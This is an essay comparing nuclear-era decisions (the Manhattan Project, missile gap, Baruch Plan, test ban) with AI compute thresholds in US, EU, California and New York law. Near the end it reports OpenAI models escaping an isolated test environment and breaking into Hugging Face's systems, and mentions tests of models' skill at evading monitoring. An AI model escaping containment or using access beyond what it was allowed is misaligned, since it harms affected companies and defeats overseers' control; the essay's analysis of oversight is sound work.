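A uranium nucleus releases neutrons as it splits, and these can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would be the first to use this in a weapon. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, in a letter that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprints in *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*. They were almost certain that a chain reaction would work in a large mass of uranium. They thought a bomb was conceivable but "much less certain", and that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. They also listed the countries with good ore and reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, a possible sign of German interest in a weapon.

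After receiving Einstein's letter, President Roosevelt set up a committee, and the physicists got $6,000. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely soon. An industrial effort to build the bomb began only two years after the committee was set up (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2005). In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) doubts that the outcome would have been very different without the letter.

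A British finding about how much uranium a bomb needs changed American minds. Most physicists had assumed that it would take tons. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, written in March 1940 by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, considered a bomb made only of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. It estimated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus, and that a sphere would sustain a chain reaction once its radius reached 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, such a sphere has a mass of about 600 grams.

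The true critical mass for a bare sphere of uranium-235 is around 50 kilograms. Neutrons hit uranium-235 nuclei much less readily than Frisch and Peierls assumed, so their estimate of the radius was about four times too small and their estimate of the mass about eighty times too small. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) still judges the analysis fundamentally sound, and it was right about what mattered most, that an aircraft could carry the weapon. But the number that first caught the British government's attention made a bomb look much easier to build than it was.

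Frisch and Peierls had no evidence of a German bomb project. They argued that Germany might have one, since all the relevant theory was in print, and that a separation plant could be small enough to escape notice. They believed that no shelter would protect against the bomb and that the only reply was a counter-threat. Britain should start at once, they argued, because it would be too late once Germany was known to have the weapon. This reasoning applies to almost any suspected rival, and an absence of evidence does not weaken it. They suggested what intelligence to look for, including German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method. They also warned that a bomb would kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use.

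The British government asked a group of physicists, the MAUD Committee, to check the idea. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought that a bomb with 25 pounds of uranium-235 would equal 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could make three bombs a month, with material for the first ready by the end of 1943. It added that the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, since no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon.

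A draft of the MAUD report reached Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, in July 1941, days after a disappointing report from the National Academy of Sciences, according to *The MAUD Report*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI. James Conant, who worked with Bush, had wanted to shelve uranium research until the war was over. By September he had changed his mind. *Moving Forward* (2014), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes him: "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first." Roosevelt approved further work in October. After another review, the Academy told the president in a November report that explosive fission might dominate military action within a few years (National Academy of Sciences, 1941).

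The records show fairly clearly that knowledge caused action. The same officials went from reluctance to urgency in a few months. The United States was still not at war and faced the same Germany, but the engineering estimate had changed. Wellerstein thinks that without the British push the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

### What Berlin and Moscow did with the same physics

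Germany also consulted its physicists. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Werner Heisenberg what a bomb would require, and Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists were not serious. In a 2018 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the historian David Holloway cited an estimate that the whole German project employed about 1,000 people. The German physicists never produced anything like the MAUD report. It is still disputed whether Heisenberg failed to work out how little uranium a bomb needed or did not try very hard.

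The Allies learned late in 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb to deter. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned from the Manhattan Project as a result. Einstein, who never worked on the project, later said that he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

The Soviet government had scientists' knowledge of how a bomb might be made for years before it hurried to build one. In 1940 two physicists in Kharkov, Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, filed a secret invention application for a uranium bomb. Maslov then wrote to the defence commissar asking for a uranium laboratory. Shpinel (2002) recalled in *Remarks on the paper by G A Goncharov and L D Ryabev* that expert reviewers doubted a bomb would work and the government did nothing. The inventions office granted the certificates in December 1946, after the Americans had shown that a bomb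 would work.

A Soviet spy sent the MAUD report to Moscow in October 1941. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. In April 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin urging a nuclear programme. American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics to keep the work secret, and Flerov correctly concluded from their absence that the Americans had a secret project. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have mattered. Reports of German work were also arriving, and in September 1942 Stalin ordered a small project.

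The Soviet bomb project stayed small even though its leaders had detailed reports from inside the Manhattan Project. In May 1945 they asked for only about 400 more people. Beria still doubted the intelligence. According to a KGB officer's letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he thought the enemy might be luring the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future. Within weeks of the United States destroying Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, which by 1951 involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium.

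The technical facts that persuaded Washington to act did not persuade Moscow, partly because the Soviet Union was fighting a desperate land war, but more because Moscow distrusted the people who supplied them. The Soviet crash programme started because the United States had publicly demonstrated the atomic bomb. Stalin did not expect war soon, but by Holloway's account he feared that the United States would use its nuclear monopoly to dictate the peace.

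### The missile gap

The next American mistake was the missile gap, the false belief about Soviet weapons that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. In November 1957 the Gaither Report, by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could build and assumed it was building that many.

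Photographs from the Corona satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, showed that the Soviet Union had fewer missile launchers than US intelligence had estimated. The official US estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers in June 1961, but it fell to 10 to 25 in September, with no large increase expected soon. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, remembered a lower figure of four.

The American missile build-up continued. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and his administration sped up the Minuteman and Polaris programmes early in 1961. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that February that there was no gap, but the White House disowned the remark. After the satellite evidence came in, McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, fewer than the Air Force wanted but far more than the size of the Soviet force justified. Factories, budgets and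 promises to Congress were already in place, and the evidence did not reverse those commitments.

Announcing accurate knowledge may even have done some harm. On 21 October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a public speech that the United States was well ahead. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin and probably heard the speech as a humiliation. A year later he put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the long-range ones he lacked.

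### Belfield's argument about mistaken races

Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, draws a warning for AI from these two episodes. Well-meaning experts believed that they were racing a totalitarian enemy, pressed for a crash programme and took part in it. The enemy was not sprinting in either case. Belfield argues that the main effect was to bring the bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the missiles by perhaps five years. He fears that AI researchers will persuade the US government to race against a Chinese project that does not exist. He advises experts to check that the race is real, to be wary of secrecy and not to give up their own influence too easily.

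He adds two other cases. In the mid-1950s American intelligence believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built more than 2,500 of its own. The Soviet Union had about 30 of the type the Americans feared in 1956 and only ever produced 93. In the 1970s Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the United States was secretly keeping biological weapons after President Nixon had abolished them, and they built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

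Some of Belfield's details are weaker than his argument. He treats the Soviet test of the largest bomb ever exploded, on 30 October 1961, as an immediate response to Gilpatric's speech, but Khrushchev had announced the test four days before Gilpatric spoke. Belfield also says that secrecy preserved the missile gap myth. That is fair for the 1950s, when doubters in the Army and Navy could not air their objections. But the speech came only a month after the September estimate, and the build-up continued after the truth was public.

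A reader of the essay objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight, since nobody in 1940 could rule out a Nazi bomb and coming second would have been appalling. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. That leaves the narrower claim that good intelligence in 1942 or 1957 would have been very valuable, and that hardly anybody stopped when it arrived in 1944 and 1961. This claim seems to me the stronger one. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), which Belfield co-wrote, borrows the term "suboptimal arming" from the political scientist Charles Glaser to describe a build-up that poorly matches a state's security environment. By that standard, the start of the Manhattan Project is defensible, and the later stages of the missile build-up are much less so.

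Another reader pointed out that the essay dwells on cases that support its thesis. American officials also made the opposite error, for example when they expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build its first bomb and it took four years. Belfield replied that he was telling a cautionary tale and had not tried to establish which error is more common, and nobody else seems to have counted.

Someone would almost certainly have built the bomb eventually anyway. Holloway stresses that physicists in several countries were following the same lines of research, and that four governments made decisions about a bomb during the war. Two Soviet physicists used a paper that Peierls had published to calculate in 1941 that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. The MAUD Committee's remark about being caught without the weapon would have applied to any great power, in peacetime as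 well as in war.

But the bomb could plausibly have been invented several years later. The American effort cost 0.4 per cent of national income in its peak year, which Congress would have been reluctant to spend in peacetime, and the Soviet project was only a modest laboratory until Hiroshima. Belfield's estimate of a decade's delay is a guess, and so is his hope that a bomb invented after Stalin's death in 1953 would have been easier to bring under international control.

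### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

A serious attempt to control nuclear weapons began with technical education. In January 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants to work out how the world might prevent a nuclear arms race. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority in Tennessee, led them. The others were three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who gave his colleagues a course in nuclear physics. In March they reported to a committee led by Dean Acheson, the secretary of state's deputy. The consultants' knowledge was mostly about inputs, the same kind of knowledge that had launched the Manhattan Project.

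The consultants started from the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can begin a chain reaction, so whoever controls uranium controls both bombs and nuclear power. The two also share most of their steps, including mining, enrichment and the production of plutonium in reactors. If nations ran those steps themselves and only promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to judge what each plant was intended for. The consultants thought such inspection was hopeless, because inspectors would need to be as expert as the people they watched, and few good scientists would want a career as police.

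The Acheson–Lilienthal report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or run every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to enrichment. Nations could carry on with safe activities, such as medical research and small reactors, under licence. The Authority would also do its own research so that it always knew as much as anyone it regulated. Violations would be much easier to detect, because any nation found mining or enriching uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no decisive lead and would still need about a year to produce bombs.

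The report is probably the best example in history of officials turning technical understanding into a rule, but it had technical faults. It relied partly on "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it hard to use in bombs, which turned out to give weaker protection than the report implied. Many American officials also thought that uranium was scarce. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's supply of uranium and thorium. Soviet prospectors found all the uranium they needed once they looked hard for it.

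President Truman gave the plan to the financier Bernard Baruch to present at the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to block that punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls later. Two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States began a series of atomic tests in the Pacific. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

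The failure is usually blamed on the veto, but Peierls doubted that dropping it would have helped. Stalin suspected that any such scheme would make the American monopoly permanent, and his own crash programme was already ten months old. The order of the steps gave him some reason for suspicion, since the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and stop its work while the only existing bombs stayed in American hands. The consultants understood reactors very well, but Stalin could not have used that knowledge to predict what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime.

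After the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, the US government asked Truman's scientific advisers whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer, Conant and the physicist Enrico Fermi opposed it, and Fermi and a colleague called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The experts best placed to judge the hazard had warned the government about it, but knowledge of Soviet progress outweighed their warning.

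### Seismology and the partial test ban

Fallout from nuclear tests eventually led to a treaty. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times its expected force and dropped radioactive ash on Pacific islanders and a Japanese fishing crew. Public pressure for a test ban grew. The American and Soviet governments each wanted to know whether they could detect cheating by the other.

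In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva to study whether nuclear tests could be detected. They agreed that tests in the air can be detected by their sound waves, radio pulses and radioactive debris. Underground tests leave only ground tremors, which can look like an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismograph should be a push. An earthquake occurs when rock slips along a fault, so some seismographs record a push first and others a pull. Comparing these first movements can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake only if they stand out from the background noise.

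The experts proposed a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They expected it to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, leaving 20 to 100 doubtful events a year that inspectors might need to visit. Nearly all their evidence on underground explosions came from one small American test in Nevada.

New data made a test ban look harder to verify. The United States carried out further underground tests that October, and the first ground movements were weaker than expected and easier to lose in the noise. American scientists calculated that the detection network could achieve only at about 20 kilotons what the experts had promised at 5. Then Albert Latter of RAND showed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity, in theory reducing the signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban,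 had to explain this to the Soviet delegation. Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were inventing excuses. The physics was sound, although some of the people looking for loopholes did want testing to continue.

The two sides then argued about how many inspections each would allow. By early 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' tests with its own instruments. The treaty did not cover underground tests, so it required no inspectors.

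Seismology explains why the treaty left out underground tests, but not why the two sides failed to agree on a number of inspections between three and seven. No seismologist could show that five would be too few. American senators distrusted the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. The treaty removed most of the fallout but did little to slow the arms race. After 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tested only underground, and each carried out more tests than it had before.

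### How far the analogy reaches when companies lead

In 1939 only a state could turn the physics into a weapon. There was no commercial market for enriched uranium, and American work on a bomb stayed small until officials chose to pay for it, so the government's understanding was decisive. AI companies, by contrast, can get money from customers and investors. Belfield estimated that an AI crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $84 billion a year. Four American technology companies invested more than $300 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI, without first having to persuade a president.

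A government therefore cannot prevent an AI race by staying ignorant, although ignorance might have delayed the bomb. Even an ill-informed government can make a race worse by adding public money, military aims and secrecy, as some advocates of an AI Manhattan Project propose. Belfield's question applies separately to companies and to states. The companies are plainly racing each other. Whether another state is running its own crash programme is a different matter, and a company that wants subsidies or lighter rules has an interest in claiming that one exists.

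The precedent for control is harder to apply to AI. Lilienthal's consultants could learn everything about the bomb in a few weeks because the government already owned the laboratories, the plants and the secrets. Officials designing a similar scheme for AI would first have to get the facts from companies. AI also has no close equivalent of uranium. Advanced chips come nearest, but researchers are still working out how well they could be used to check an agreement between states.

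## Compute thresholds in US and EU law

When officials in Washington and Brussels wrote the first rules for frontier models in 2023, they chose to regulate by training compute because they wanted something they could count. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had built their plan around uranium for a similar reason: inspectors could find it, weigh it and keep count of it. A compute threshold applies legal duties to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. Its designers understood training fairly well, but training then changed. The thresholds are therefore a good test of whether technical knowledge gives governments better rules, and of how long the benefit lasts.

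### Why regulators chose compute

Governments use compute as a proxy for dangerous abilities, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Regulating the abilities themselves would be more direct, but developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, and by then someone may have stolen the weights or used the model to do harm. Developers know roughly how much compute a large training run will take before it starts, because they plan it well in advance. Legislators can also write a compute threshold into a statute as a single number. Since Belfield expected only five to ten companies to matter at the frontier, a high threshold would spare everyone else the paperwork.

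Compute was also once a good indicator of capability. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and GPT-4 was better at practically everything. Belfield assumed this trend would continue. He warned that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

For a language model, a rule of thumb gives the compute without any knowledge of the chips:

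C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments the model trains on. To predict the next token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes

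6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

That is above the EU threshold of 10^25 and below the US threshold of 10^26. A developer could double both the parameters and the tokens, reach 9.6 × 10^25, and still be just under the US threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those. An outsider who knew a model's total parameter count, but not how many it uses per token, could overestimate its compute several times over.

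Experts suggested the figure of 10^26 before any government adopted it. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of the research group GovAI and more than twenty co-authors proposed rules for frontier models and gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold. The co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Jess Whittlestone, who had argued in 2021 that governments should monitor AI themselves. A presidential order that October used the same number. The order did not explain the choice, but the timing suggests that expert advice shaped the rule. Some of the experts worked for AI companies, which fits Dickinson's worry about capture, although it would be odd for those companies to want a rule that burdens only the largest companies.

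### What the four laws require

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | How officials can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government | The Commerce Secretary could redefine it |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the weights | The Commission can amend it, and can designate smaller models |
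| California's SB 53 | 10^26, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish transparency reports and report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework and send the state quarterly risk summaries | A state department recommends changes each year and the legislature decides |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, with a similar revenue test | Much the same as California, plus registration | The legislature can amend it |

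President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also made companies report large data centres, so that officials might notice a large undeclared training run. The Commerce Secretary could adjust the technical conditions without going to Congress. But the next president could also revoke the order without Congress, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office. Training GPT-4 had used about a fifth of the threshold amount of compute, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models, which was arriving when Trump revoked it.

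In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations, low enough to include GPT-4. The Commission presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. Outside experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of a code of practice that explains what developers' duties involve.

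Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified version, as if it had developed the model, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A company that used 2 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning would be well below it, even if the result were far more capable. If the company cannot find out the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

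California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom then convened a group of researchers, who concluded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that compute was the most attractive cost-based measure but worked best in combination with others. Senator Scott Wiener's press release the following month, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, attributed the new provisions of SB 53 to the group's recommendations. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee drew on the same report when it amended the bill, and added a revenue test to avoid overburdening startups.

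This is good evidence for the oversight prediction, because the documents link what officials learned to the clauses they wrote. It is weaker evidence about the threshold. The 10^26 figure was already in Biden's order and in the bill that Newsom vetoed, and the experts' advice to combine measures led to a second test, based on company size, which does not measure what a model can do.

SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it sets no safety standards of its own. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), companies design the safeguards and disclose their evidence because they hold much of the expertise, while the state checks their claims and learns enough to write better rules later. Outsiders can already check developers against their published frameworks. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog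 group, argued that OpenAI may have broken the law by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

New York's act began with Alex Bores, a state legislator with a background in computer science. Amendments negotiated by Governor Kathy Hochul brought its wording close to that of California's law, so New York partly relied on California's expertise. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

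### How changes in training weakened the measure

Post-training has made a model's compute a poorer guide to its ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discusses pretraining loss, roughly how badly a base model predicts text before post-training. Radar Digital summarises the data in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which relied more on reinforcement learning, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

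The comparison between companies is rough because they measure loss on different data. Loss also doesn't measure compute. The laws count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but one of these can apparently add much more ability than an operation used in pre-training. A regulator may therefore see the same total for two models with very different abilities.

Developers also spend more compute when a model answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a 200-billion-parameter model uses 4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to reason for 100,000. The extra operations don't change the model's training compute, and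 none of the four thresholds counts them. For models already above the threshold, the EU's code of practice partly addresses this by treating a material rise in capability from extra compute at the time of use as a reason to update the risk report.

Distillation opens a wider gap. Suppose a developer uses the 200-billion-parameter model from the first example to write 10 trillion tokens of training text, then trains a new 50-billion-parameter model on them. The training run takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations. The EU's method also counts the operations used to generate synthetic data, which adds 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24. The total of 7 × 10^24 is still below the EU threshold, although the new model has learned from one above it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025, before Hochul's amendments, also covered models distilled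 from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given ability. At the low end of the estimates Barnett collected, the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. An ability that took 10^26 operations, the American threshold, in October 2023 would then have taken about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, less than half the EU's threshold. At that rate, the compute needed for an ability falls from the American threshold to the European one in about two years.

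Legislators can use a compute threshold to single out the largest developers or to catch models with a particular dangerous ability. In 2023 one number could serve both purposes, because only the largest models had worrying abilities. As training runs grow, a threshold aimed at the largest developers should rise, which is what Belfield expected. But one aimed at a dangerous ability should fall as training becomes more efficient.

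### Which laws still reach models below 10^26

Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic colleague clarified that the figure includes post-training.

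A hypothetical Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would be at six times the EU threshold. Once Anthropic put it on the European market, the company would have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report incidents. If training had taken only 8 × 10^24 operations, the presumption would not apply, but the Commission could still designate the model because of its abilities or its number of users. Even if Executive Order 14110 were still in force, it would not require a report on either model.

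California's position is less obvious because SB 53 defines both a frontier model and a frontier developer. Under the official definitions from the California Department of Technology, a company becomes a frontier developer once it begins to train a single model with more than 10^26 operations. Commenters in the LessWrong thread guess that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above this threshold. If they are right, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one.

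That status does not mean the main duties apply to all its products. The transparency report, the safety framework and the quarterly summaries concern frontier models, and a model trained from scratch with 6 × 10^25 operations is not one. California therefore cannot require a transparency report on it, even if it outperforms every model the law covers. Anthropic may still publish one voluntarily.

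One clause widens the definition. Developers must add the compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the compute of the model they started from. A base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model after another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. A small upgrade to a model already above the threshold also counts, because the total includes the original model's compute. But the clause refers to changes that a developer applies to an earlier model, so the count for a student model trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs seems to start at zero. The result is probably similar in New York, whose definitions are close to California's.

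A company can use far more compute in total than a single training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs a round $2 an hour. A run at the threshold then needs about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The run would account for less than 2 per cent of that. Much of the rest presumably goes on serving customers and on experiments, which the count for any one model leaves out.

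### Facts that regulators cannot demand

Kaplan's disclosure was voluntary, and it surprised people who follow the subject closely. One commenter in the LessWrong thread had estimated that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold. After the disclosure, he considered that his estimate might be about four times too high. Such estimates are uncertain partly because chips perform at least twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An outsider who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how many days, still has to guess which number format it used.

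A regulator without legal powers has the same problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines models that companies use internally, for example to write code or speed up AI research. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then demands information, then checks compliance. For an internal model, authority depends on how much compute went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it, but the regulator often cannot compel the company to reveal these facts until it has established its authority. An internal model may also go unnoticed, while a released one at least attracts customers, journalists and outside researchers.

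New York requires large frontier developers to file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. The office therefore knows which companies to watch, but not which internal models they have. California has no such register. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials request code, data and weights, but they would first need to know which developers to ask.

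Both states require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that these are only summaries, which neither state has an independent way to verify. Developers must also review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". In the EU, internal models may fall under the Act, but detailed reports on a model's capabilities are due only when it goes on the market. By contrast, the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors inside power plants, where they have live access to monitoring data.

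Even outsiders whom a company invites in face limits on what they can disclose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the evaluator's study of the company's internal use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster, but METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason is serious if knowledge of inputs spreads a race, but the redactions leave officials relying on conclusions they cannot check. A confidential report to a regulator would be one way to let officials see the evidence without giving it to other developers.

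Incident reports should give regulators a second source of knowledge, but they are limited more by which incidents the law covers than by compute thresholds. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. According to KQED, California's law did not require OpenAI to report this because the reporting duty applies to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Developers have 15 days to report a covered incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

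The EU's duty is broader, but its scope is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

The Hugging Face breach seems to have prompted more action in California than any technical briefing. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In September Newsom ordered a review with a new group of experts. Their recommendations, set out in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include state safety standards, independent testing at every stage of training and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Officials proposed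 stricter rules after learning about a hazard, as the oversight argument predicts, but they learned about it from an accident, and existing state law had not required the company to tell them.

### The threshold as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that a compute threshold should only be an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, with the precautions for each model then based on evaluations. On this view, it hardly matters that compute is a crude measure of danger, because better tests follow.

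The defence works for models that a filter catches unnecessarily. In the EU, a developer can argue that its model is harmless, so a mistake only creates some paperwork. But nobody is obliged to examine the models that a filter misses, so the defence does not work for them. A first filter should therefore be set too low rather than too high, and 10^26 is no longer low enough. If most of a leading developer's new models fall below that threshold, including some of the strongest, the filter is missing much of what it was meant to catch. The defence is much more convincing in the EU, which has a lower threshold and the power to designate smaller models.

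California could lower the compute figure in its law without burdening small companies much, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A startup that crossed a lower line would mainly have to publish a short transparency report. Supporters of the law prefer a narrow scope. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation praises the clear boundary that the compute and revenue tests create, although it thinks the definition of a frontier model could be better.

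The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. Its recommendations must keep the term "frontier model" applying to models at the frontier, and Kaplan's disclosure is a strong reason to lower the compute threshold. The department must also prefer definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Developers can readily apply a compute threshold before training, but outsiders would struggle to verify it. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published his figures. Any change to the definitions now needs a new law. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition directly, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee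 (2025).

Measures other than compute also have faults. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan replied that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would combine tests of a finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring and the share of AI research that AI performs. A 2026 federal order also uses a capability benchmark. Such tests measure something closer to the danger, but they cannot be run before the model exists, which is the problem that led regulators to use compute. A regulator that wants notice before a training run begins still has to rely on a forecast, and compute remains the easiest thing to forecast for a single run.

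## US chip export controls and the DeepSeek surprise

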